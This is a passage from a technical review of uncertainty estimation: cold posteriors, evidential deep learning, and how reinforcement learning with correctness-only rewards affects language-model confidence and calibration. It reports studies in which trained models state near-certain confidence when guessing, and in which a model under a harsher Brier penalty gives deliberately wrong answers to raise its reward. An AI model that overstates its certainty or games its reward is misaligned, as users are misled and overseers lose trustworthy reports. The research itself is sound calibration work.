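The most direct evidence about cold posteriors on unfamiliar data comes from Odgers, Riegler and colleagues' *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026). They studied mean-field inference, mostly in linear regression. This approximation gives each weight its own independent bell curve.

Suppose all the training inputs lie on the line x1 = x2. The data then determine the sum of the two weights well but give no information about their difference. Independent bell curves for the two weights cannot represent this, so the approximation spreads the information evenly across both directions. In one such case, the exact variance of a prediction for an input of length 1 is 0.11 along the line and 1 at right angles to it. The approximation gives 0.2 in both directions, which is too high for familiar inputs and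 far too low for unfamiliar ones.

Cooling multiplies the approximate variance by the temperature T in every direction. Setting T = 0.56 gives the correct variance of 0.11 on the line, but it also lowers the variance perpendicular to the line to 0.11, a ninth of the correct value. Correcting the perpendicular variance would require T = 5, which gives a warm posterior.

Odgers and colleagues prove that the approximation's variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never lower than the exact posterior's. They also compared the two on several real regression datasets. Temperatures below 1 gave the closest match on training data and on familiar test data. The best-matching temperature was always higher for unfamiliar test data than for familiar test data, and was often above 1.

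Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary. They trained a small and a large network on a sine curve, and the large one was less certain around the training data, as the theory predicts. They did not test how cooling affects a neural network on unfamiliar inputs. The newer study by Cheng and colleagues did not test this either. It covers temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001, but it measures only accuracy, likelihood and calibration on three standard image datasets. Kapoor and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on pictures of clothing in which cooling raised accuracy by about 0.25% but generally did not improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs to match.

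A cold posterior can also help in tasks that use uncertainty estimates. *Priors Matter* (2025), a study of agents that learn to play simple video games, notes that these agents start with little data and rely on their uncertainty estimates as well as their predictions. Agents with colder posteriors still scored higher. This shows that the agents did better with less uncertainty, but not that their uncertainty estimates were accurate.

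Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature on held-out data. If those data are familiar, the regression results suggest that the chosen temperature will be too low for unfamiliar inputs. Li and Hoiem had the same problem with temperature scaling. Faces of unfamiliar ages needed a higher temperature, but results on familiar faces gave no reason to choose it.

### Networks that output their own evidence

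Averaging many networks is slow, so evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to get an uncertainty estimate from a single network. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each of K classes. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If S is the sum of these parameters, the predicted probability of a class is its parameter divided by S, and the uncertainty is K/S.

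| Evidence for cat, dog, rabbit | Predicted probabilities | Uncertainty, K/S |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 7, 0, 0 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 79, 9, 9 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 99, 99, 99 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows have the same probabilities, but the network has no evidence in the first row and plenty of evidence in the last that the classes are equally likely. An ideal network would give the output in the first row for a photograph of a bus.

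The original training loss averages the squared error over the Dirichlet distribution. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, write it as two sums over the classes:

loss = Σ(y − p)² + Σp(1 − p)/(S + 1).

Here y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and p is the predicted probability of each class. The first sum measures the error of the prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution.

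For a picture of a cat, the second and third rows of the table have the same prediction and the same squared error, 0.06. The variance part is 0.031 in the second row and 0.003 in the third, so the third row's loss is about 30% lower. For fixed probabilities, the variance part falls as the evidence on a training picture increases, whether or not the label agrees with the prediction. The benefit of adding evidence shrinks quickly, roughly as 1/S².

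In *R-EDL*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) argue that the variance part pushes evidence to grow without limit and worsens overconfidence. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 without it and tested how well the networks separated those pictures from house numbers, using AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, depends only on ranking. Removing it from the original method raised AUPR from 79.1 to 83.2, but the original's results varied by 3.7 points between runs. In their improved version, which also changes the constant added to the evidence, removing it raised AUPR only from 84.0 to 85.0, which is within the variation between runs. In a test with just five training pictures per class, the gain was a clearer 1.1 points. The variance part seems to harm separation slightly, but AUPR doesn't measure how much confidence it adds.

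The usual version of the loss also penalizes evidence for the wrong classes. In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) object that this penalty leaves evidence for the correct class unrestrained. A network can then reduce its loss by enlarging its features and weights, which can produce large amounts of evidence even for random noise. The earlier model with a shared weight showed the same kind of spillover.

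### Why labels don't teach a model how unsure to be

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) make a more general objection, which applies to other losses too. Labels provide information about class probabilities, because the frequency of heads is evidence about a coin. They provide no examples of the correct amount of epistemic uncertainty, which depends on what the learner knows. Their argument has three steps:

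- The model outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, and the loss is the average of an ordinary loss over that distribution.
- Ordinary losses such as squared error and the likelihood loss are convex, so the loss at the average probability is never higher than the average of the losses.
- The model therefore minimises its loss by putting all its belief on a single set of probabilities, however few examples it has.

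After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior for the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.12, and its average likelihood loss on those tosses is 0.546. A model that is certain this probability is 0.8 has a loss of 0.500. Minimising the loss thus rewards the model for understating its uncertainty about the probability, regardless of the number of tosses. Bengs and colleagues note that expected accuracy has a similar flaw, since it rewards a model for understating the noise in the labels.

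The standard remedy is to add a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from a flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is small enough, the model's estimated uncertainty is always zero, and that if λ is too large, some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data. Their proofs don't establish whether some values in between avoid both problems. They also point out that a Bayesian prior counts once for the whole dataset, while this penalty applies to every example, so more data does not reduce its influence.

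The method does better in their simulations than the theorems suggest. With a fair coin and λ = 1, uncertainty fell steadily from 9.6 after 10 tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, on a scale from zero to about 10. It depended almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ. For example, 100 tosses with λ = 1 and 1,000 tosses with λ = 10 both gave 8.19. A penalty that counted only once, like a Bayesian prior, would behave the same way. The simulations do support the other criticism, that the researcher's choice of λ largely determines how unsure the model appears.

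### The penalty weight is a temperature

The link to cold posteriors is exact in one version of evidential learning. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, analysed a loss that replaces squared error with the likelihood loss and penalises evidence for all classes, including the correct one. They prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference with each label's likelihood raised to the power 1/λ, where λ is the temperature T of a cold posterior. The raised likelihood is a pseudo-likelihood because its values no longer add up to 1 across the classes.

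If the network is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss, it assigns evidence of 1/λ to the labelled class of every training picture. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the evidence is 100, the predicted probability is 101/110 = 0.92, and the uncertainty is 10/110 = 0.09. With λ = 1, the probability is 0.18 and the uncertainty is 0.91. Neither the probability nor the uncertainty depends on how many similar pictures the network has trained on. With unlimited data, the evidence for each class becomes proportional to its true probability, but the total stays at 1/λ, so the uncertainty doesn't change and the predicted probabilities remain closer to an even split than the true ones.

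Carlotti and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are systematically overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. This conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which determines the evidence only for inputs from the training distribution. A network that assigned the same amount of evidence to every input would be overconfident on unfamiliar ones, but the theorem does not show that networks do this.

Their repair makes the evidence depend on how common similar inputs were in training:

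evidence = n × density × class probability.

Here n is the number of training examples, and a separate model estimates the density of the training data around the input. The density approaches zero far from the data, so by design the evidence does too, and the prediction returns to an even split even though the loss does not train the model to do this.

The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar pictures come from CIFAR-100 or show house numbers. "Distance" is the sum, over the classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and an even split. It is zero for an even split and 0.9 for complete certainty in one of ten classes.

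| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | Distance, CIFAR-100 | Distance, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential learning | 75.4% | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| R-EDL | 89.6% | 0.848 | 0.874 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Re-EDL | 89.4% | 0.860 | 0.910 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 96.1% | 0.907 | 0.963 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Density-based evidence | 95.0% | 0.900 | 0.966 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

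The original method was the least confident on unfamiliar pictures, which is the opposite of systematic overconfidence. Its accuracy was also poor and varied by 15 percentage points between runs, so the networks may not have learned much. Averaging networks in an ensemble gave only partial protection against overconfidence. The ensemble separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures well but remained quite confident on the unfamiliar ones. Its distance of 0.52 is the same as that of a single prediction that gives 78% to one class and spreads the rest evenly.

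Re-EDL is a later version of R-EDL. According to Hayta and colleagues, its developers argue for dropping the penalty on wrong-class evidence. Re-EDL had almost the same accuracy as R-EDL and better separation, but its predictions on unfamiliar pictures were much more confident. The same happened when Carlotti and colleagues trained on handwritten digits. The encouraging-loss experiments could not confirm this combination of better separation and greater overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. The comparison is between two published methods, though, so the missing penalty may not be the only cause.

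Removing n from the density-based formula gives a cleaner comparison, because it divides all the evidence by the same large number. Putting n back sharpened every prediction. This corrected severe underconfidence on familiar pictures, where the Brier score, the squared distance between prediction and label, improved from 0.77 to 0.10. It also added confidence on the unfamiliar pictures of CIFAR-100, where the distance from an even split rose from almost zero to 0.33. The two sets became no harder to separate: AUROC stayed at 0.900, as it must when every input's evidence grows by the same factor.

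### Replies to the criticism

According to Hayta and colleagues, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that evidential networks can detect unfamiliar inputs well, even though their outputs should not be read as Bayesian measures of epistemic uncertainty. The separation figures for Re-EDL support the claim about detection, but they do not show that its uncertainty estimates are accurate.

Hayta and colleagues drop the variance term from the loss and score only the predicted probabilities. On recordings of spoken commands, this worked about as well as the original method for deciding which answers to withhold. They also show that an ordinary softmax classifier fits the same framework, with the exponential of each logit as its evidence. But a loss that depends only on the probabilities doesn't determine the total evidence, because multiplying all the Dirichlet parameters by ten doesn't change the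 probabilities.

Tang and colleagues instead restrain the evidence for every class and replace the last layer with one that caps the evidence any input can receive. The cap prevents extreme certainty, but an unfamiliar picture can still receive as much evidence as a familiar one.

Bengs and colleagues consider reducing λ as the dataset grows, which would let uncertainty fall with more data, but they object that the researcher would then control the model's uncertainty from outside. The density-based method also uses outside control, but with a justification, since the evidence depends on the amount of nearby data. Its weak point is the density estimate. On the spectra of galaxies and quasars, with stars as the unfamiliar class, its AUROC was only 0.68, compared with 0.74 for the ensemble. Carlotti and colleagues attribute this to stars sharing many features with the training classes and to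 a training set too small for a good density estimate.

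## Does rewarding only correct answers make language models overconfident beyond their training tasks?

Developers teach language models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This is the expected-accuracy objective, which is maximized by putting all the probability on one answer. Accuracy usually rises along with confidence on the training task, but on other tasks confidence may rise while accuracy does not. In the most direct test, overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks increased clearly in one model and almost not at all in two others.

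### Why a guess costs nothing

RLVR needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a numerical solution. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same question, drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its own probabilities.
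2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that tokens in solutions with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in solutions with a negative advantage become less likely.

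If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

A wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive a reward of 0, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 more on average than "I don't know". Suppose the model answers "I don't know" seven times and guesses once. If the guess is right, its advantage is 2.65, and training makes guessing more likely. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are 0, and training does not make guessing less likely.

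Kalai and colleagues (2026) proposed penalizing wrong answers, a scheme that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) build on in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with probability p of being right earns 4p − 3 on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. RLVR is the case t = 0, where any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile.

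### Token probability and stated confidence

In step 4, RLVR directly changes the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. It directly changes the confidence the model states as a percentage only if the training solutions include such a percentage. Otherwise, stated confidence can change only because it depends on the same weights, as happened to the unfamiliar logit in the earlier model with a shared weight.

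Token probability is a poor measure of a model's confidence in its answer when the model reasons first. Suppose a model answers 12 in half of its attempts at a problem and 15 in the other half. Once it has written out working that leads to 12, the probability of writing "12" may be 0.99, even though it reaches that answer only half the time.

### One training task and six others

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third. They tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six datasets of other kinds. AUROC measures how well the model's stated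 confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before RLVR | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, after RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, before RLVR | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets, after RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Calibration seems to have improved on HotpotQA and worsened on the other datasets, although confidence rose by about the same amount on both. If the model was overconfident throughout, adding its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) gives an average confidence of about 0.93 before training and 1.00 after it, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, more than confidence did, but by less than one point on the other datasets.

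The same sum for each unfamiliar dataset gives an average confidence of about 1.00 after training every time.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | Implied confidence before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 13.5% | 12.4% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.8% | 62.2% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 88.6% | 90.8% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
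| GPQA (expert-level science) | 39.5% | 39.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 46.8% | 38.6% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 73.5% | 80.1% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

GPQA is the clearest example of increased overconfidence, because accuracy stayed the same while implied confidence rose by 9 points. On MATH-500, most of the increase in ECE came from a fall in accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy rose more than confidence, so overconfidence fell slightly.

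Damani and colleagues' histograms support this reading. After training, nearly all stated confidences on HotpotQA were between 0.9 and 1, and on the other datasets they collapsed to 1. Scores that hardly vary can't rank answers, which explains the AUROC of 0.50. The original model's AUROC was only 0.54, so its stated confidence barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones even before RLVR. The token probabilities of the trained model's answers still separated them somewhat, with an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA and 0.60 elsewhere.

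### How solid is the increase?

Damani and colleagues did not ask for confidence in the same way before and after training. The original model had instructions to consider its confidence and write it down along with its answer. The RLVR model had learned to write only its reasoning and an answer, so they appended a half-finished sentence to its output for it to complete with a number from 0 to 100. (They also used that sentence on the original model, but only when it failed to give a valid number.)

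This difference might matter a lot. When the RLVR model had to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its ECE on the six datasets was 0.39 instead of 0.46. The original model had 0.40 with its own, shorter prompt. Changing the prompt therefore changed ECE about as much as RLVR appeared to. Without a result for the original model under the longer prompt, it is hard to say how much of the increase training caused.

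Two other models, trained on the same HotpotQA questions, showed almost no increase on the six datasets:

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, before | 16.4% | 0.79 | 47.8% | 0.48 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, after | 61.7% | 0.38 | 50.8% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 61.1% | 0.34 | 62.8% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 62.7% | 0.36 | 65.5% | 0.29 |

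Implied confidence on the other datasets rose by 3 or 4 points in OLMo-2 and Qwen3, but accuracy also rose by about 3 points. The ranking of answers by confidence on those datasets got slightly worse in OLMo-2 (AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.53) and slightly better in Qwen3 (from 0.59 to 0.62). So outside the training task, RLVR made all three models more confident but only one clearly more overconfident.

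Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 maths problems from Big-Math. On three maths datasets, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.9% and ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26. On five datasets outside maths, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 52.5%, but ECE also rose, from 0.45 to 0.49. If all of this final error were overconfidence, the model's average confidence would equal its accuracy plus its ECE, which is impossible because the sum is above 1. The model must therefore have been underconfident on some of its correct answers, so overconfidence does not account for all of the increase in ECE.

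### Why would stated confidence rise at all?

Tan and colleagues had three small models, with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights, state a confidence with every answer during training. The correctness-only reward did not depend on this number, so a right answer earned 1 whether the model stated 5% or 95%. They compared this reward with seven that did depend on the stated confidence, some of which penalised overstatement more heavily than others. Models trained on correctness alone were generally the most overconfident, and overconfidence shrank as the penalty for overstatement grew. These tests used the same kinds of question as the training.

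One possible explanation is that training reinforces high confidence numbers because they tend to appear with correct answers. If a model tends to write "90%" after correct solutions and "70%" after wrong ones, "90%" appears mostly in solutions with a positive advantage. Step 4 raises the probability of every token in those solutions, including the number, so the model also writes "90%" more often after wrong solutions.

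This can't explain the increase in Damani and colleagues' RLVR model, because the solutions it produced in training didn't state a confidence level. If training caused that increase, it did so through weights that the model uses both to solve problems and to rate its solutions.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed making the reward depend on the stated confidence. The model writes an answer and a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

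c − (q − c)².

The second part is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), and prove that it rewards both accuracy and calibration. An answer with probability p of being correct earns, on average,

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The slope of the average reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when q = p. At that point it equals p², which increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, RLVR gives an average reward of 0.6 whatever confidence the model states. RLCR gives 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%.

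| Trained on | Tested on | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy | RLVR ECE | RLCR ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | Three maths datasets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Big-Math | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The RLCR model also had to write an analysis of its uncertainty, and this analysis accounts for a small part of the gain. When the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA skipped the analysis, its ECE on the six other datasets was 0.26, still far below the 0.39 of the RLVR model with an analysis.

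Calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks, and the remaining ECE of 0.21 combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. On SimpleQA, the model was right 12.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, which must be mostly underconfidence because confidence can't be more than 8.7 points above that accuracy. If all the errors on each dataset were in one direction, average confidence would have been about 0.46 on SimpleQA and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only 15 points when accuracy differed by 79. The model was no longer certain of everything, but its confidence was a poor guide to which unfamiliar subjects it was bad at.

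Ranking improved more reliably. The average AUROC on the six datasets was 0.68, compared with 0.50 after RLVR.

In a variant of the Big-Math training, the model carried a habit from maths into other tasks. Before the reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues trained the model on 500 worked examples with uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. ECE on the five other datasets fell to 0.18, but accuracy dropped to 43.8%. On questions unrelated to maths, the model often found the right answer but then put an arbitrary number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, with an ECE of 0.21.

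### Paying a language model for low entropy

The experiments so far compare RLVR with no RLVR, which changes much more than confidence. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied only the strength of a confidence term. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems with GRPO and added αH to the objective being maximised, where H is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. A positive α therefore rewards spread-out predictions, and a negative α rewards confident ones. They tested α values of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002.

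They measured confidence as the average log probability per token and compared correct responses with incorrect ones. Before training, correct responses had higher probabilities. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them. The increase was largest with α = −0.001, followed by 0, 0.001 and 0.002, so rewarding low entropy made the model more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

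It is less clear that the model became worse at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. Log probabilities can't exceed zero, so the gap between two averages shrinks as both approach it. If correct responses average −0.4 and incorrect ones −0.6, dividing every value by ten reduces the gap from 0.2 to 0.02 but leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged. Jin and colleagues didn't report AUROC or ECE for the four settings. They also didn't specify which questions the responses answered for this comparison, so it can't count as evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

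Jin and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the model's predictions on the prompts themselves, which reflects how uncertain it is about each next word of a user's request. During training, this entropy fell sharply on familiar prompts, which were competition maths problems from AIME 2024, and less on unfamiliar prompts from IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. A positive α kept the entropy higher. They found the same difference between familiar and unfamiliar prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from another developer.

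Sharpening on maths therefore extended to other text, but was weaker there. This does not by itself show overconfidence, because predicting a user's wording is different from being sure of an answer, and prompt entropy had almost no correlation with accuracy on the maths tests. The model also improved on tasks outside its training, from 22.7% to 30.2% on IF-Eval and from 3.6% to 7.9% on a coding test, so some extra confidence there would be justified.

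### Rewarding right answers or penalising wrong ones

GRPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Jin and colleagues separated these two effects by training some models only on tokens with non-negative advantages and others only on tokens with non-positive ones. The accuracy figures are averages over 64 responses per question, and the last column combines coding and instruction-following.

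| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy, maths | Accuracy, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RLVR | 0.37 | 20.4% | 13.2% |
| All tokens | 0.018 | 45.0% | 21.1% |
| Only tokens from better-than-average solutions | 0.015 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| Only tokens from worse-than-average solutions | 0.88 | 42.7% | 18.7% |

(The first entropy figure comes from a sample of 1,000 training prompts.) Nearly all the sharpening came from rewarding correct solutions. A model mostly writes tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so rewarding a correct solution makes those tokens even more likely. Penalising a wrong solution moves probability from its tokens to the alternatives. Training with penalties alone improved the model's maths about as much as training with rewards alone, and left its predictions more spread out than before training.

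Jin and colleagues also trained a version that raised α whenever entropy fell below its original level. Its maths accuracy was 45.4%, slightly higher than with ordinary GRPO, so the model could get better at maths without its predictions becoming more concentrated.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a partial exception. Training it only on worse-than-average solutions still raised the average probability of both its correct and incorrect responses, which the account above does not predict.

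### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the structure of RLVR causes overconfidence. They claim that without an entropy bonus, the best possible model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. Their detailed proof supports only the weaker claim that any mixture of correct solutions earns the full reward. A model that divides its probability evenly between two correct solutions therefore does as well as one that always gives the same correct solution.

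Ma and colleagues add that certainty learned on training questions will extend to similar inputs, because a model's logits change smoothly while the correct answer can change abruptly, as when one number in a maths problem is altered. But smoothness constrains the model only near its training questions, so the argument does not apply to a question about medicine, and they did not test it on new subjects.

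Their main theorem concerns methods such as RLCR that reward accuracy and calibration together. According to the theorem, when a model is overconfident and its correct solutions tend to have higher confidence, the direction that most improves accuracy works against the direction that most improves calibration. This is because shifting probability towards correct solutions also shifts it towards confident ones, while calibration requires less confidence.

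The proof assumes accuracy is fixed when calculating the effect on calibration, but the other objective changes accuracy. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.9 on correct solutions and 0.7 on wrong ones. Its overall average confidence is 0.78, so it is overconfident by 38 percentage points. If training makes it right 50% of the time and those two averages stay the same, its overall confidence rises to 0.80 but its overconfidence falls to 30 points.

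In general, if d is the difference in average confidence between correct and wrong solutions, raising accuracy by 10 points this way raises average confidence by 10d points. Since d cannot exceed 1, confidence never rises faster than accuracy. For overconfidence to grow, training must also make the model more confident in the individual solutions it writes. Jin and colleagues observed such an increase in token probabilities, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it assumes that the confidence of each solution is fixed.

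### Calibration on the training task

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths and averaged the results over five maths tests.

| Measure of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

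Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on both measures, as it did on HotpotQA, because accuracy rose more than confidence did, but ranking got worse on both. GRPO also lowered ECE on all five tests for Qwen3-14B, the largest model in any of these studies.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GRPO worsened overconfidence. They rely on positive calibration error (PCE), which they define as the part of ECE that comes from groups of predictions where confidence exceeds accuracy. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By their formula, PCE can never be larger than ECE, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. They must have calculated PCE differently, perhaps by averaging only over the overconfident groups. If so, the rise for token probabilities means that the overconfident predictions were further off on average, though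 there may have been fewer of them.

The paper's own method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), has the model write a solution followed by a numerical confidence. The reward for correctness affects only the solution's tokens, and a separate reward affects only the confidence. The target for the confidence is halfway between the result of that solution (1 or 0) and the share of correct solutions in its group of eight. Separating the two rewards helped in practice, although the theorem behind it is weak. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without the separation.

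RLCR's measured effect on accuracy depends on what it is compared with. It reached 56.5% accuracy in Ma and colleagues' experiments, 4 points below GRPO without a request for confidence but 1 point below GRPO with one. Damani and colleagues also found a difference of 1 point or less on the training tasks.

DCPO penalises the absolute distance between a model's stated confidence and a target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model solves a question 60% of the time and can't tell which of its solutions are right. The targets are 0.8 for correct solutions and 0.3 for wrong ones. The model minimises its average penalty by always stating 0.8, which overstates its chance of being right by 20 points. At a success rate of 40%, the best number is 0.2, which understates it by 20 points.

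The distortion is greatest when the training target is only whether each solution was correct, because the best confidence to report is then 1 for any success rate above 50% and 0 for any rate below it. Questions with success rates of 55% and 95% would both get a confidence of 1, so confidence would no longer show which was more likely to be answered correctly. Ma and colleagues tried this target and got an AUROC of 0.72 on the AIME 2025 maths competition, compared with 0.95 for the mixed target. The gap almost disappeared on the larger MATH-500 test, where both targets scored 0.86.

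### When the model cannot know the answer

HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs are nearly unanswerable, since the model can get them right only from memory or by guessing. Damani and colleagues tested their models on 500 new questions with the same mixture of complete and missing evidence as the training data. The RLVR model was right 46.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.54, which implies that it was certain of every answer. The RLCR model was right 44.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.80.

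In one case, both paragraphs about the actor Jacques Sernas's nationality were missing. The RLVR model answered "American" without mentioning the gap. The RLCR model noted that the text didn't give his nationality, inferred "French" from his films and stated a confidence of 0.4. Sernas was a Lithuanian-born Frenchman. Inexperience with such questions doesn't explain the RLVR model's certainty, because two thirds of its training questions had lacked evidence in this way. Its reward did not encourage it to treat them differently.

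Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake. They then told the trained model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE on the six unfamiliar datasets was 0.35, better than RLVR's 0.46 but worse than RLCR's 0.21. This reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. *AbstentionBench*, which they cite, covers a wider range of unanswerable questions and found that training models to reason often makes them worse at declining to answer.

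A reward for calibration can also make a model give up too easily. Tan and colleagues showed this by doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR. An answer with probability p of being right then earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model gets a higher reward for failing when p is below 0.5. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, this threshold rises to about 0.65.

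They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with two of the paragraphs removed at random, and compared accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

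As the formulas predict, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy by the largest proportion on hard questions, where p is usually low. On a difficult maths dataset, accuracy fell almost to zero with both the doubled Brier score and the logarithmic score. Damani and colleagues had seen no such collapse when they used a logarithmic score on HotpotQA, but they measured accuracy on questions that came with all the evidence, where giving up would less often earn a higher reward.

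Some of the responses that Tan and colleagues count as deliberate failures were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the evidence needed to answer a question is missing, many users would prefer that response to a guess. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the model should then answer "not enough information" with full confidence or give its best guess with a confidence near zero.

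## What happens when confidence is rewarded without checking the answer?

Some training methods reward a model for being confident in its answer without checking whether the answer is right. They use the model's own prediction in place of a label, so researchers can apply them to unlabeled inputs that the original training did not cover. This raises the model's confidence on unfamiliar inputs directly, rather than as a side effect of training on familiar ones.

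The entropy penalty works this way when it is the whole objective. With two classes, where a logit z gives a probability p, lowering the entropy pushes the logit by

z × p(1 − p).

The push has the same sign as z, so the model becomes surer of whichever answer it already prefers. The push is zero when the model is evenly split, strongest at a confidence of about 82%, and fades as confidence nears 100%. Training on a single input never changes the model's answer to that input, so it can't improve accuracy there. Accuracy can improve only when training on some inputs changes the answers to others through shared weights.

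### How shared weights can correct a mistake

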